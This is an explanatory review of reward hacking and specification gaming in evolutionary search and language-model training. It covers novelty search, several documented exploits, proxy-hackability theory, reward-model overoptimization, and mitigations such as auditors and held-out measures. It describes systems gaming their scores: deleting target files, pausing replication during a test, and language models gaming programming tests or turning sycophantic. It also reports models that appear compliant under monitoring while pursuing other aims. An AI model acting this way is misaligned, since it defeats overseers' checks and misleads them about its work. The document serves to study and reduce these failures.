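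The experiment did not directly test networks whose weights evolve, which Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation. The near-chance result applies to small text changes judged on one or two long, erratic runs per task. The same arithmetic applies to evolving weights, however, because it depends only on the number of candidates, the noise and the size of the true differences. The closest parallel is genetic algorithms that accept or reject whole networks. Metoyer's evolved rewards showed a similar pattern when all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower with new seeds. Evolution strategies on language models are less similar because they never accept an individual copy. Qiu and colleagues' best results, gains of around 50 points on Countdown, are also much too large to be luck, because the sampling error on that test is about one point.

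Zeng and colleagues suggest adding checks of intermediate behaviour, such as whether an agent runs a test after editing a file. In a preliminary analysis, some of these checks were 13 to 57 times less noisy than the final pass-or-fail result. They note that an agent that passes more of these checks does not necessarily solve more tasks. Selecting on the checks could therefore reduce noise but introduce a systematic error.

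### Slopes that lead away from the goal

A fitness function is *deceptive* when the right solution scores highest, but following improvements in score leads the search away from it. In a simple example from *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), a simulated robot has to drive through a maze to a goal. Its fitness is a constant minus its straight-line distance from the goal when time runs out. A robot that reaches the goal gets the best possible score, but the maze also has dead ends that stop just short of the goal, with a wall in between.

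Suppose a robot is scored on how close it finishes to the goal. It is stuck in a dead end 20 units from the goal, and the only way through leads back to a point 60 units away. Each small step along that route lowers its score, so selection removes the networks that take it. Running each robot 25 times would only measure the misleading score more accurately. An evolution strategy's averaging doesn't help either if all the perturbed copies end in the same dead end, because those that finish closest to the wall still score highest.

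*Novelty search*, which Lehman and Stanley had introduced in 2008, ignores the distance to the goal while it searches. It rewards a network for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer first chooses a description of behaviour, here the robot's final position, and the program keeps an archive of past behaviours. A new behaviour x has the novelty

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

which is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours μᵢ in the archive and the current population. Suppose earlier robots stopped 10, 11 and 12 metres along a dead-end corridor, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 11.5 metres has a novelty of 0.5. One that turns back and stops at 4 metres has a novelty of 6.5, so it gets offspring, although it is further from the goal. Once the dead end is full of archived positions, stopping there earns almost nothing.

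Lehman and Stanley ran the NEAT algorithm with three kinds of selection. The third gave every network a random score. In a later test they removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that robots could leave it.

| Maze | Novelty search | Fitness search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

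Novelty search took about 18,000 evaluations on average to solve the medium maze, while fitness search took about 56,000. On the hard maze, selecting parents by fitness was no better than selecting them at random. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked further than those evolved for distance, so its success is not limited to mazes.

### Archives and evolution strategies that explore

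Novelty search discards useful information when the score does lead towards the goal. *Quality-diversity* methods look for networks that are both good and different from one another. One such method, MAP-Elites, divides the range of possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best-scoring network in each. If the floor of the maze is a grid of 100 squares, a new robot competes only with the best earlier robot that stopped in the same square. A robot that stops far from the goal can therefore survive and have offspring if it is the best in its square. Noise affects the scores in every cell. If 100 equally good networks with noise of 5 points have competed for a cell, the winner's score is about 12.5 points too high.

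Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought these ideas to evolution strategies with large networks. Their methods keep several central weight vectors instead of one, with a shared archive of their behaviours. In each generation the program picks one of these vectors, favouring those with novel behaviour, and updates it by

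θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ [w·Fᵢ + (1 − w)·Nᵢ] εᵢ,

where n is the number of perturbed copies, Fᵢ is the reward of copy i and Nᵢ is its novelty. The three variants differ in the weight w:

- **NS-ES** sets w = 0 and follows novelty alone.
- **NSR-ES** sets w = ½ and converts both quantities to ranks first, so that neither dominates because of its units.
- **NSRA-ES** starts at w = 1, lowers w when the reward stops improving, and raises it again when the reward recovers.

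Suppose one copy goes further into a dead end and has the best reward rank, 0.5, and the worst novelty rank, −0.5. Another turns back and has the opposite ranks. With w = 1, the update moves towards the first copy and away from the second. With w = 0.5, both get a weight of zero, so the direction depends on the other copies. If w falls to 0.3, the first copy gets −0.2 and the second 0.2, so the search starts to move out of the dead end.

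Conti and colleagues tested the variants on a simulated humanoid, using its final position as the behaviour. On open ground, the plain evolution strategy earned more reward than NS-ES and NSR-ES, and about as much as NSRA-ES. NS-ES still learned to walk in every run, though its updates didn't use the reward. A second task rewarded the humanoid for distance travelled but placed a three-sided enclosure in front of its starting point, so walking straight ahead led into a trap. Conti and colleagues report that, on this task and on Atari games, the new methods escaped local optima where the plain evolution strategy got stuck, and reached higher scores.

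### Novelty as a proxy

Novelty search still requires a designer to decide which differences in behaviour count, so a critic can object that it only replaces one hand-chosen proxy with another. Comparing robots by their final positions works in a maze because the task is to get somewhere, and the designer knew that. Removing two outer walls let robots reach endless new final positions by wandering across empty ground, so learning to steer through the maze earned no more novelty than wandering did. The success rate fell from 39 in 40 to 5 in 100.

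In Lehman and Stanley's other tests, the amount of detail in the description of behaviour mattered less than whether it separated dead ends from useful intermediate positions. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, giving a description of 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly. When the description distinguished only 16 regions, the search still succeeded but took about three times as many evaluations. When they used the fitness score itself as the description, the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. That score treats two robots at equal distances from the goal as identical, even if one is in a dead end and the other is on the only route through. A designer may not know in advance which positions the description needs to separate.

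Conti and colleagues had the same problem with the humanoid. Its reward also depended on energy use and the force of impacts, which can't be determined from its final position. They suspect that a fuller description of its behavior would close the gap to the plain evolution strategy on open ground, but they expect such a description to be hard to construct and to need more computation.

The objection is weaker against novelty than against a fitness function, because novelty doesn't determine which network the designers finally use. Lehman and Stanley's program checks every robot against the goal, and NS-ES returns the policy with the highest average reward it has found. A poor description of behaviour therefore mostly wastes evaluations. A mistake in the fitness function still affects the final choice, and a search that tries many more kinds of behaviour may be more likely to find one that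 the function overrates.

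## How selection exploits errors in the fitness function, and what reduces it

If a mutation produces a behaviour that the fitness function overrates, as the walking robot's score overrates the final lunge, selection spreads that behaviour as it would a real improvement. Researchers call such a behaviour an *exploit*, although the process doesn't require a plan.

### From accident to majority

Suppose 99% of the robots in a large population cover 10 metres, and the other 1% cover 11 metres because their weights make them lunge forward just before time runs out. Under *fitness-proportional selection*, a robot's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score, so a lunging robot leaves on average 1.1 times as many offspring as a steady one. If the offspring inherit the lunge, the ratio of lunging to steady robots starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 in every generation.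 Lunging robots outnumber steady ones after 49 generations, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107, which is more than 99.

| Generation | Lunging robots (%) | Average score (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 10.01 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 10.06 |
| 40 | 31 | 10.31 |
| 49 | 52 | 10.52 |
| 60 | 75 | 10.75 |
| 100 | 99 | 10.99 |

On a graph of the average score, this would look like slowly improving walking.

Selection by rank is faster. In noiseless tournaments between two random robots, the lunging robots grow from 1% to 72% of the population in seven generations. If the program keeps the top ten of a hundred, a single lunging robot supplies a tenth of the next generation, and its descendants then fill all ten parent places. Both methods would give the same result if the lunging robots led by only one centimetre.

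Under proportional selection, the line of a single mutant with a 10% advantage still dies out by chance about 82% of the time. But the same mutation can arise again, and if it arises ten separate times, the chance that at least one line spreads is 86%.

In an evolution strategy, an exploit spreads through a weighted average rather than by copying individuals. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evaluated 798 perturbed copies of a network in each generation and averaged the perturbations of the best 50, weighted by rank. Their formula gives the best copy 8.2% of the total weight, the fiftieth 0.02%, and the remaining 748 none.

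Suppose a copy triggers an exploit, and outscores every copy that doesn't, whenever its noise in one particular direction exceeds three standard deviations. About 0.1% of copies will do so at first. The first update moves the centre by about 0.27 standard deviations in that direction, which more than doubles the share of copies that trigger the exploit, to 0.3%. The next three updates raise it to 1.5%, 22% and 72%. Noisy scores or a more complicated trigger would slow this down.

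Evolution can find an exploit before a real solution, and is more likely to if more weight vectors produce the exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes light-seeking robots that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved. Some spun towards the light instead of steering with small corrections, because spinning took up a much larger part of the space of possible weights. Spinning happened to be a good solution, but the same effect can lead the search to an exploit first.

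### Six documented cases

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers who work on digital evolution for stories of results that had surprised them. All six cases below appear in their collection. The Q\*bert bug also appears in the original experiment by Chrabaszcz and colleagues.

| Type of error | Intended goal | Fitness function | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirement | Simulated creatures that jump high | Greatest height of the block that started lowest | Tall poles that tip over and swing their foot into the air |
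| Omitted requirement | A repaired sorting program | Whether the output is in order | A program that always returns an empty list |
| Simulator error | Smooth braking of aircraft on a carrier | Low simulated stress on aircraft, cable and pilot | Forces so large that the calculation overflowed to zero |
| Simulator error | Skilled play of the game Q\*bert | Game score | A sequence of moves after which points accumulate without progress in the game |
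| Interference with scoring | A repaired program with correct output | Closeness to target output stored in files | A program that deletes the target files |
| Interference with scoring | Digital organisms that do not replicate faster than their ancestors | Replication rate, with faster mutants removed after a separate test | Organisms that stop replicating during the test |

In cases of omitted requirements, the program computes the score correctly, but the score leaves out something the designers took for granted. Peter Krcah's creatures, for example, did raise their lowest block, and an empty list contains nothing out of order. Krcah had first rewarded the height of the creature's centre of gravity, but this sometimes produced tall towers that never moved, so he rewarded the height of the lowest block instead. Jumping then seemed to improve nearly tenfold, and he discovered the somersaults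 only by watching the creatures.

Simulator errors can give high scores to behaviour that would fail in the real world. Robert Feldt expected the aircraft braking problem to take many generations, and became suspicious when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These solutions produced a braking force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. Karl Sims had a similar problem with simulated swimmers. His program calculated motion in steps, with small errors that grew when movements were fast. Creatures gained speed from these errors by rapidly twitching small body parts.

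In Q\*bert, the agent completes the first level in a particular way, and then the platforms blink, the next level never starts, and the score climbs to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues give the previous best as about 24,000, and report that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of the bug. In the five-hour training runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the best of three Q\*bert networks averaged 263,242 points over 30 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. If a successful episode is worth nearly a million, the exploit worked in only about a quarter of the best network's episodes. An unreliable exploit can still spread, because copies that happen to succeed get the top ranks.

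When a program interferes with scoring, scores may no longer reflect behaviour. After one program deleted the target files, the scoring code gave perfect marks to every program in the population, so the scores could not distinguish working programs from broken ones. Charles Ofria tested every mutant organism separately and removed those that replicated faster than their parents, but he always used the same test inputs. Organisms that stopped replicating when they received those inputs survived the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment. When he randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that performed their speed-increasing tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing.

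*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists comparable cases for language models. They range from padding answers, because longer answers tend to score well, to rewriting the tests that score a program. The same three-way division covers most of these examples, though the boundaries aren't sharp. For example, someone who wanted only a high Q\*bert score wouldn't object to the bug.

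These cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened, so the selection overstates how often exploits occur. But exploits are also under-reported, because researchers usually fix a faulty fitness function before running the experiment they publish. Lehman therefore argues in his 2019 paper that the problem may be more common than the published record suggests.

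### Proxies that no search could hack

We can avoid depending on anecdotes by asking whether a proxy would be safe under every search method. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and the intended objective *hackable* if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the intended objective. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy and objective are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy score never lowers the score on the intended objective.

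Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the proxy and the owner's reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The robot might ignore the kitchen, but no set of rooms scores higher on the proxy than another set while being worth less to the owner.

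That safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. If the robot can act at random, the same proxy becomes hackable. Switching from a policy that always cleans the kitchen to one that cleans the attic half the time raises the proxy score from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true value from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its *visit counts*, the discounted number of times it is expected to take each action in each state. The proxy and the intended objective use different weights. Unless the two sets of weights rank all policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value, some small change to the visit counts raises one sum and lowers the other. That change is available if the designers allow every small variation around some policy. Restricting the search to nearly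 optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets still contain every small variation around some policy.

The result is different for finite sets of policies. According to the corrected theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without being constant, as long as the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. A computer can store only finitely many weight vectors, so this theorem is arguably the relevant one for trained networks. But it guarantees only that such a proxy exists, not that distance walked is one.

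Neither theorem depends on the optimiser, so both apply to evolution as much as to RL, but neither can predict how often hacking occurs. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition counts pairs of policies that a search is unlikely to encounter. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward function would be hackable if some policy solved climate change but left the dishes dirty, though training the robot to clean dishes is very unlikely to produce that policy.

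*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, has a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must correlate with the intended objective under some reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on that objective than the reference policy. Suppose the lunging robot, worth 7 metres, scores highest on the proxy, and the reference robot is worth 5. The proxy isn't hackable in this sense, even though a steady walker worth 8.5 scores lower on it. This definition assumes that the search finds the proxy's maximum, so it is less informative about a search that stops early.

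### True quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model could optimise a reward model before its answers got worse. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with six billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller models. They could then compare the small model's score, the proxy, with the large model's score, which they called the *gold* score.

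They tried PPO and *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n is much like one generation of selection among answers, with no reproduction. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves that fitted were

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for RL,

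where α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when the program chooses among about 1,400 answers, and drops to 1.16 with 60,000.

The winner's curse doesn't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score on average, but by less than the proxy score. A decline requires errors that grow, or become more common, in the answers that optimisation favours.

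Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the problem. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early and did not improve the best gold score available at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings.

The curves depend on the optimiser. RL needed a much larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n for the same gain, but at equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, since a model can change in ways that affect neither score. This matters for evolution strategies, because most of their movement through weight space has little effect on the score.

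*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Too much training lowered quality, as judged by GPT-4. The curve for RL fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't identify the shape of the decline very precisely.

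Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the training data limit the gain. In their mathematical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. They prove that a policy trained on M comparisons, with an expected KL divergence of at most K, can improve the average true quality by at most

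s√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data limit is 3.6 standard deviations. Doubling M raises it by only 5%, to 3.8. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), which is 6.4 here, moving further from the original model cannot raise the limit and gives the policy more opportunity to follow the proxy's errors.

The bound holds for every way of using the comparisons, including evolution. Because it is only an upper limit, it doesn't predict the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. It also relies on a strong assumption, that the qualities of different answers are independent. This would make comparisons useless for judging answers that weren't compared, whereas people train reward models so that they will generalise to such answers. Still, the predicted form fitted experiments well. With a 70-billion-weight model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, it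 explained 97–99% of the variation in true reward, for both best-of-n and a method that shifts the policy's probabilities.

### Rare errors of enormous size

The shape of the error distribution can matter more than the average size of the errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes *light-tailed* errors, whose large values become rare at least exponentially fast, from *heavy-tailed* errors, whose large values become rare more slowly. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, while errors that exceed t with probability 1/t² are heavy-tailed.

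With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an extremely high average score while behaving almost exactly like the original model. Suppose errors above one million occur with probability 10⁻¹² under the original model, and a new policy raises that probability to 10⁻⁵. The average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.00015. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. A KL penalty therefore does little to prevent this gain when errors are heavy-tailed, though it strongly discourages the same gain when they are normally distributed.

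Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for selection above a threshold, which is how truncation selection works in a very large population. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, stricter selection eventually brings the average true quality of the selected candidates back to the population average. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error has the 1/t² tail. The average true quality is then about 0.8 for candidates that score above 3, 0.5 above 5, 0.2 above 10 and 0.1 above 20. It falls because nearly all of the highest scores come from large errors. If the independent error has a light enough tail and true quality has no upper limit, average true quality keeps rising with the threshold.

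The KL result for heavy tails holds without independence, but it proves only that the bad policies exist, not that training finds them. The reassuring results for light tails require independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models probably violate.

They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, and a search for high-scoring nonsense found only small gains. Mixing the highest-scoring nonsense into 1% of answers would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, at least in those two models.

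A bounded score can't have an infinite average, so a language model scored by its percentage of correct answers can't fail in quite this way. It can still fail badly if an exploit earns 100%. The Q\*bert score, which jumped from thousands to nearly a million, is closer to the heavy-tailed case. Ranking limits how much such a score can affect one update, but it doesn't remove the exploit's advantage.

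### Exploits that affect other behaviour

An exploit may have wider effects in a language model than in the digital-evolution cases, where it mostly ruined one experiment. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that learns to exploit its reward in one area can acquire wider misbehaviour, such as appearing compliant under monitoring while pursuing other aims when unobserved. Beigi and colleagues also report a smaller effect of their own, in which training a model to game programming tests made it 22.5% more *sycophantic* (inclined to agree with users at the expense of accuracy), although it got no reward for doing so. These models learned by RL, so the results don't show whether the same would happen under an evolution strategy.

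### Patching, and looking at what evolved

The usual remedy, which often works, is to correct the fitness function and run the search again. Sims let his creatures settle before measuring their speed, which stopped them from gaining speed by toppling. GenProg, the system behind the empty list and the deleted files, produced properly repaired programs after researchers changed the scoring or forbade certain actions. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates in the main environment along each line of descent and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

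But each patch fixes only a known exploit, and selection can then exploit the next-largest error. After Krcah corrected his fitness function, somersaults evolved instead of towers. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Using the physicists' model of the forces, the search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

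Patching also depends on somebody noticing the problem, which is one argument for human judgement during the search. Marc Schoenauer's reconstructions of underground rock scored well on a standard criterion from geophysics, but a seismologist could see at once that they were absurd. Lehman suggests *interactive evolution*, in which people choose the parents or give demonstrations or advice. He treats this as a direction for research and doesn't report tests of how well it prevents exploits.

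Time and fatigue are the main difficulties with having people watch the trials. If a search runs 300 generations of 100 robots, watching every twenty-second trial takes 167 hours. Watching only the winner of each generation takes 100 minutes and would probably reveal a crude exploit soon after it began to win. A reward model would reduce the work further but would make errors of its own.

People's judgements can also be wrong. Lehman gives the example of a cleaning robot that might hide the mess under a rug if people rate it after a quick glance at the room. Skalse and colleagues cite a real case in which a robot trained on human feedback placed itself between the camera and an object, which the reward model wrongly treated as a grasp.

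### Several reward models and a trained auditor

An *ensemble* scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. Averaging reduces the models' independent errors but not the errors they share. If the shared and independent errors each have variance 1, averaging five models reduces the total variance from 2 to 1.2, and adding more models can't reduce it below 1. Taking the lowest score also doesn't help when every model overrates the same answer.

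*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of ensembles. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies still exploited errors shared by all the models in an ensemble.

Beigi and colleagues compared an ensemble with their own method, which trains two networks, a "hacker" and an "auditor", against each other. The hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught by the auditor, which learns to recognise the hacker's answers from the reward model's internal signals. They then freeze the auditor and use it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training a new policy. The table gives their results for a Llama model with eight billion weights.

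| Measure | Before RL | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Ensemble | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 49.8 | 36.4 |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
| Average answer length (word-pieces) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 | 157 |
| Gamed programming tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 43.7 | 40.6 | 18.4 |
| Solved hidden programming tests (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 36.5 | 38.4 |

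The ensemble removed about half of the increase in sycophancy caused by PPO, but only 31% of the increase in gamed tests, and it lost much of the improvement in helpfulness. The auditor did better on every measure in the table. However, the model trained with it still gamed nearly five times as many tests as before training, and the evidence comes from the team that designed the auditor. The auditor is also another learned proxy, and because it is frozen during the final training, a policy might find answers that the auditor has never learned to recognise.

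### Varied simulators and real robots

Varying the test conditions can reduce or remove the advantage of an exploit, even if nobody has identified it. Suppose a fault in one physics engine adds 5 metres to a robot's measured distance. If the program averages scores over five engines and only one has the fault, the advantage falls to 1 metre. If it uses the lowest of the five scores, the advantage disappears, but selection may also eliminate good gaits that fail in one badly calibrated engine. Neither method adds requirements that all five tests omit, such as not damaging furniture.

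Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues wanted simulated agents to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Ellefsen's team presented food and poison in strict alternation, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Varying the order at random solved the problem.

Testing on real hardware removes simulator errors, but evolved solutions can still depend on the particular conditions of the test. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two signals apart. It worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it relied on peculiarities of that one chip.

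Real trials are slow, so some methods use only a few. In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Koos, Mouret and Doncieux treat performance in simulation and agreement with reality as separate objectives. They run a few evolved controllers on the physical robot and measure how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. A statistical model then predicts that difference for controllers that have run only in simulation, and selection favours those that perform well in simulation and have a small predicted difference. A gait that covers 12 metres in the simulator but 4 on the floor would score well on the first objective and badly on the second.

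The method found effective controllers for a small wheeled robot and a four-legged one with about ten physical trials each. It reduces errors in the simulator but not in the goal, so a lunge that works equally well on a real floor still transfers perfectly. The predictions are also less reliable for behaviours unlike those already tried on the robot, which may well include new exploits.

### Evolved tests and held-out measures

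A second search can look for situations in which a policy fails. Lehman proposes using quality-diversity methods to evolve varied test scenarios, and cites work that used evolution to find images that fool a vision network and to probe a robot's navigation system. The tests and policies can also *co-evolve*, changing together so that a policy can't do well by adapting to one fixed set of tests. Beigi and colleagues' hacker and auditor are similar, but are trained by gradients instead of evolution.

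The search for tests needs its own measure of failure. A search for situations where the robot's distance score is low may find slippery floors, but it won't find the lunge, because the lunge scores well. Finding exploits requires a second judgement that can disagree with the score, either from a person or from a measurement the score doesn't use. Designers who suspect a particular exploit can also make that exploit available during the search, as Metoyer recommended after the reset-action test.

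A *held-out measure* is one that is not used in selection. It is most useful when it measures something different from the fitness function. For the walking robot, it might be the proportion of trials in which the robot reaches a marked spot upright and able to keep walking. Measuring distance on new floors would be less useful, because a robot that lunges would still score well. If fitness rises while the held-out measure falls, the designers have reason to stop the run or examine the behaviour.

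A held-out measure can easily become part of selection. Ofria used his separate test only to remove mutants, but removing them was a form of selection, and the organisms evolved to pass the test. Designers also turn a held-out measure into a fitness score when they use it to choose the best of many runs or the best checkpoint of one run. Even a single pass-or-fail check at the end becomes less reliable if designers keep restarting until a run passes. If the check wrongly passes 5% of faulty networks, and ten independent runs each produce a faulty one, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping a further measure in reserve and using it once, on the network they intend to deploy.

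## Whether evolution strategies hack rewards less than reinforcement learning

Most remedies for reward hacking change the score or add a second check on it. Qiu and colleagues suggest the training method also matters. They call evolution strategies "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than RL, and infer that models fine-tuned this way are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. Their evidence is one experiment, and they give two arguments to explain its result.

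### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer briefly. They wrote down the shortest correct answer to each prompt and used the reward

R = −|length of the model's answer − length of the shortest correct answer|,

with lengths in characters. On the rescaled version they report, 1 is an exact match in length and 0 is a miss by 2,000 characters. The model trained on only two prompts, the sum 3 + 5 and a question about whether penguins can fly. They tested it on eight others, such as the capital of France and the number of days in a week, and sampled 20 answers to each.

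The content of an answer has no effect on this reward, so "Milan" scores the same as "Paris" for the capital of France. A model that answered all eight test prompts with the same three meaningless symbols would miss the target length by about one character on average and score 0.999.

The team ran GRPO with eleven strengths of KL penalty, from β = 0 (no penalty) to β = 1, and ran the evolution strategy without a penalty at three noise scales. They ran each setting with four random seeds, using 1,000 updates per run and 30 answers per prompt. The table shows selected settings with an average reward above 0.85, with standard deviations across runs.

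| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original model | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none seen |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none seen |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none seen |
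| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none seen |

With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. The evolution strategy reached similar rewards without ever doing so. The averages in the first two rows leave out the GRPO runs that hacked the reward. Leaving them out may be why GRPO seems to stay closer to the original model with no penalty than with β = 0.0167, since those runs had probably moved far from it.

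A slightly larger penalty stopped the hacking. At β = 0.0167, GRPO's reward was almost as high as the best evolution strategy's, though its KL divergence was about twice as large and its results varied more between runs. The evolution strategy's clearest advantage here is convenience, because it needed no penalty, whereas Qiu and colleagues expect the best β to depend on the problem and require an extensive search to find.

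The evidence that evolution strategies avoid hacking altogether is weak. None of the 12 runs showed hacking, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence. The evolution strategy also stopped well short of the maximum score. Its reward of 0.919 means missing the target length by 162 characters on average, so the model with three meaningless symbols would have scored higher than every model in the table. The team measured reward and KL divergence but did not count correct answers. They treated low divergence as a sign that the model had kept its abilities, so a short wrong answer in ordinary words would not have shown up as hacking.

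### One random draw or thousands

During training, GRPO samples each token of an answer from the model's probabilities. The evolution strategy adds random noise only to the weights, and each perturbed copy then always picks its most probable token. Qiu and colleagues argue that randomness at every step gives RL more chances to sample a single action that hacks the reward. Once such an action earns a reward, GRPO's update makes it more probable.

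For rare exploits, arithmetic supports the claim that evolution strategies hack rewards less. Suppose a nonsense symbol that earns a high reward has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each of an answer's 100 steps. With 30 answers to a prompt, GRPO has about a 26% chance of sampling the symbol in each update and a 95% chance of sampling it at least once in ten updates. In evolution strategies, a perturbed copy that decodes greedily produces the symbol only if the noise makes it the most probable choice at some step.

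The two methods also respond differently when a sample hacks the reward. If one answer in a group of 30 hacks and the other 29 get equal scores, the hacked answer has a z-score of √29, or about 5.4. GRPO then uses backpropagation to raise the probability of exactly the symbols in that answer. If one of 30 perturbed copies hacks and the other 29 get equal scores, that copy has the same z-score, but with α = σ/2 the evolution strategy moves θ only about 9% of the way towards it, so the central model may still not hack.

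The argument is weaker for exploits that need several coordinated actions. If an exploit takes five unusual steps, each with a probability of 1%, sampling finds it on average once in ten billion answers. A single change to the weights could make all five steps more likely at once, so an evolution strategy might find the exploit sooner. If the exploit is already the model's usual answer, both methods find it easily.

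### Whether a hacked network has good neighbours

Qiu and colleagues' other argument concerns the smoothed objective. It has three steps:

1. An evolution strategy maximises the average score of a cloud of perturbed networks, while RL maximises the score of a single network.
2. Few of a hacked network's neighbours in weight space score well, because small changes to the weights usually destroy the hack.
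3. The average score around a hacked network is therefore low, so the evolution strategy doesn't settle there.

The claim about evolution strategies in step 1 follows from the formula for the smoothed objective, and an experiment with a simulated humanoid shows that the effect can matter in practice. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, compared walking policies of about 167,000 weights trained with an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a policy-gradient method. When they added random noise to the weights of policies that performed about equally well, the evolution strategy's policies were much more robust than the others. Exposure to noise alone doesn't explain the difference, because the genetic algorithm makes offspring with the same kind of noise but scores each one individually.

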